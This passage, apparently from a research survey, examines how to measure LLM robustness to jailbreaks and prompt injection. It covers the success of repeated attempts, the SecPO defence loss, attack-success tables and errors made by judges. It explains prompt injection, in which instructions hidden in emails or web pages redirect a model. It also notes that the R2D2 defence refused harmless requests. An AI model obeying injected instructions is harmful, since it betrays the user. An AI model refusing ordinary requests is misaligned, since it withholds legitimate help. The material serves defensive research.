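Anyone can check this limit by looking up counts in a table, but it does little to stop the strongest attack. Across ten models, that attack's average success rate was 89% without the limit and 82% after Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attack to comply. These measured rates don't guarantee that a stronger attack would do no better, and they cover only single messages. The limit also doesn't account for meaning, so a judge still has to decide whether the model gave a harmful answer.

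### Repeated attempts

A language model that draws its replies at random may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 attempts, that chance is 63%. To keep it below 1%, the defender needs a $p$ of at most about 1 in 100,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, so a test on a few hundred prompts provides very little evidence of robustness to an attacker who makes many attempts.

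*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that one automated attack takes an average of 34 seconds and about \$0.03 to find a jailbreak.

The formula requires the failure rate for a single request, which may be higher or lower than the average over many requests. If one request in a thousand always succeeds and the others never do, the average is again 0.1%, but repeating any one request doesn't help the attacker. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to work.

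In a small test of this effect, *MixAT* samples ten replies to each harmful prompt at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. As the temperature rose, the average share of harmful replies hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful increased. Sampling only one reply per prompt would have missed this increase.

As with the spam filter, the threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets, whether that limit applies per account, and whether the attacker can see the replies.

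### Instructions hidden in documents

Some attackers can't write the prompt at all. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an email or web page that the model reads for them contains the attacker's instructions. This makes the correct behaviour much easier to define, because the model should respond as if the instructions weren't there. If $x$ is the clean input and $x_{\text{inj}}$ the same input with an injection, an ideal model $p^*$ satisfies

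$$p^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = p_0(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $p_0$ is the undefended model. This is attack invariance of the whole distribution of replies. Refusing everything violates it, provided $p_0$ is useful.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, turn this equation into a training loss. Let $y_w$ be a reply that follows the user and $y_l$ one that follows the attacker. Their loss is

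$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, uses $p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})$ in the denominators, so it measures progress relative to a model that the injection has already fooled.

Suppose the undefended model prefers the user's reply $y_w$ to the attacker's reply $y_l$ by 50 units of log-probability on the clean input, but prefers $y_l$ by 50 on the injected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, both losses equal 0.127 when the expression inside $\sigma$ is 2. Under Meta-SecAlign's loss, a model can reach that value while preferring the attacker's reply by 30 units. Under the new loss, it has to prefer the user's reply by 70. CAPO had already used the clean prompt for its reference model in 2024, because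 using the attacked one made training unstable.

Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposed injections, another scored the results, and training used the best of 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. They had tried the faster embedding attack but didn't find it effective.

The table gives attack success rates. The adaptive attacks adjust to the defended model. The last row is for a 27-billion-parameter model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.

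| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive search A, 800 attempts | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Adaptive search B, 800 attempts | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Tool-using tasks, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two defences look equally good against fixed injections, but one of them fails against nearly every adaptive attack. Unlike the refusal methods above, SecPO achieved its gains with almost no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues assume the model is told which text to trust, so it doesn't have to infer a user's intentions from the wording.

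The result for tool-using tasks is based on 80 cases, so the true attack success rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%. The main tests also exclude attackers who can read the model's weights. Even within the tested threat model, a 12% success rate would be far too high for an agent that can send money.

The larger model trained only on injections saved from the smaller model's training, yet it did about as well. In *MixAT*, training on attacks prepared in advance worked much less well, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded against Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. One difference is that the MixAT researchers prepared their attacks against the undefended model, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacks had to succeed against a model already being trained to resist them.

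### Can anyone measure this robustness?

Every success rate above depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful may have failed. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a perfect judge would solve jailbreaking, since a developer could use it to screen every reply. A judge good enough for research is easier to get, because people can check a sample of its decisions and it doesn't have to run in real time.

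Repeated attempts magnify a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 0.1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, 800 attempts will make a perfectly robust model appear to fail on 55% of requests. Chen and colleagues found that the official test for one benchmark, which looks for a particular word in the reply, produced 67 false alarms in 1,024 outputs. When they required nine verdicts from three language models to agree, the rule made no errors on the same outputs.

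Inconsistent test conditions can also give misleading results. Developers usually wrap a user's message in a standard format called a chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier researchers had tested safety with this template and usefulness without it. R2D2 looked both safe and useful in those tests, but with the template it refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". Its refusals depended partly on the grammar of a request rather than its content.

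Results are also noisy and hard to repeat. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against a published model with latent adversarial training, but on 67.5% when the MixAT researchers retrained the model with the public code. With only 40 requests, even a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* takes the pessimistic side of this debate. The evidence on refusals largely supports it, since both the perturbation set and the error depend on judgements about meaning. Prompt injection is a partial exception. In the tool-using tests, an attack succeeds if the model calls the malicious tool, which a program can check without reading the reply. This makes the error well defined, but the set of possible injections is too large to search completely, so the measured attack success rate is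 only a lower bound on the worst case.
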